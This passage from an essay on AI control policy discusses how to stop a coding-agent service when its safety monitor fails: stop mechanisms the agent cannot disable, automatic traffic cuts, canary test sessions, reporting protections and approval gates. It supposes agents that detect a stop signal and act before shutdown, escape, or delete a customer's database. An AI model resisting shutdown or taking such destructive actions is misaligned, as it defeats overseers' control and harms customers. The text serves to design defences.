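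The stop must also work without the agent's help. Perez wants a mechanism under which the agent can neither judge whether a valid command binds it nor disable whatever enforces the command. Some ordinary shutdowns fail this test because they signal a program to finish up and wait until it does. Carlucci and colleagues also list the possibility that an agent detects the stop signal and acts before the shutdown completes. The table therefore has staff cut an escaped agent's network access before they suspend it. This may leave a job half done.

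### Operators who would rather not declare

The ten-minute limit starts when the traffic is cut, so an operator could gain time by failing to notice the outage. Carlucci and colleagues say a stop can also fail when a controller knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it, or assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Companies may also become more reluctant to shut down their models as the models become more widely used. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products yet depended on either.

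The surest remedy is to make the declaration automatic, so that it does not depend on the operator. The service can cut its own traffic when the monitor stops sending a signal. To catch a monitor that is running but no longer detecting bad behaviour, a separate program can insert a test session of known bad behaviour. It has to do this often, because with hourly tests a silent failure could use twice the budget before anyone noticed. A test every minute would add 60 sessions an hour to the existing 20,000. The test sessions should be ones that a working monitor always catches, or the service will slow down unnecessarily.

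An operator could still switch off the test or ignore its result, so other people need ways to report a lapse. California and Connecticut forbid frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but an hour's monitor outage would rarely qualify as such a danger. Large developers must also keep an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on it every quarter. A rule for lapses would need to protect reports of any undeclared failure of a listed safeguard. It would also need to treat a company leniently if it promptly declares an accidental failure, as American pilots are treated when they promptly report accidental violations.

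Customers can sometimes see a failure before the developer admits it. Perez proposes that when a company using a high-risk system submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period. He also proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act has them inform the provider first. These changes are better suited to a monitor that has been missing things for weeks than to one that has suddenly crashed.

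### Agents faster than responders

At full traffic the service starts more than five runs a second, and an agent can delete a database before anyone has read the first alert. A time limit reduces the number of runs in which this could happen, which is useful when each run is unlikely to end badly, but it can't ensure that no customer loses a database.

The first response therefore has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic restrictions where people would intervene too late, for example when a model is about to output the design of a new pathogen or when someone is copying its weights. The equivalent in the coding service is a gate that blocks any change to a live system unless the monitor has just reported that it is working. Staff would spend the ten minutes deciding whether to repair, extend or stop, while the most dangerous actions waited for individual approval.

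Automation has another drawback besides false alarms. Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn who it is and what it wants, and an instant block would alert the intruder. That may justify a delay inside a sealed test, where the agent can't hurt anyone, but on live systems it would mean risking customers' data to gather that information.

Some harms are too serious for any of these allowances. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that people can learn from failures of a new technology and recover from them, but not when the harm would be irreversible or of high consequence to society. If an agent could cause such harm, for example through access to the controls of a power grid, its time limit for running without a monitor should be zero, whatever the formula gives.
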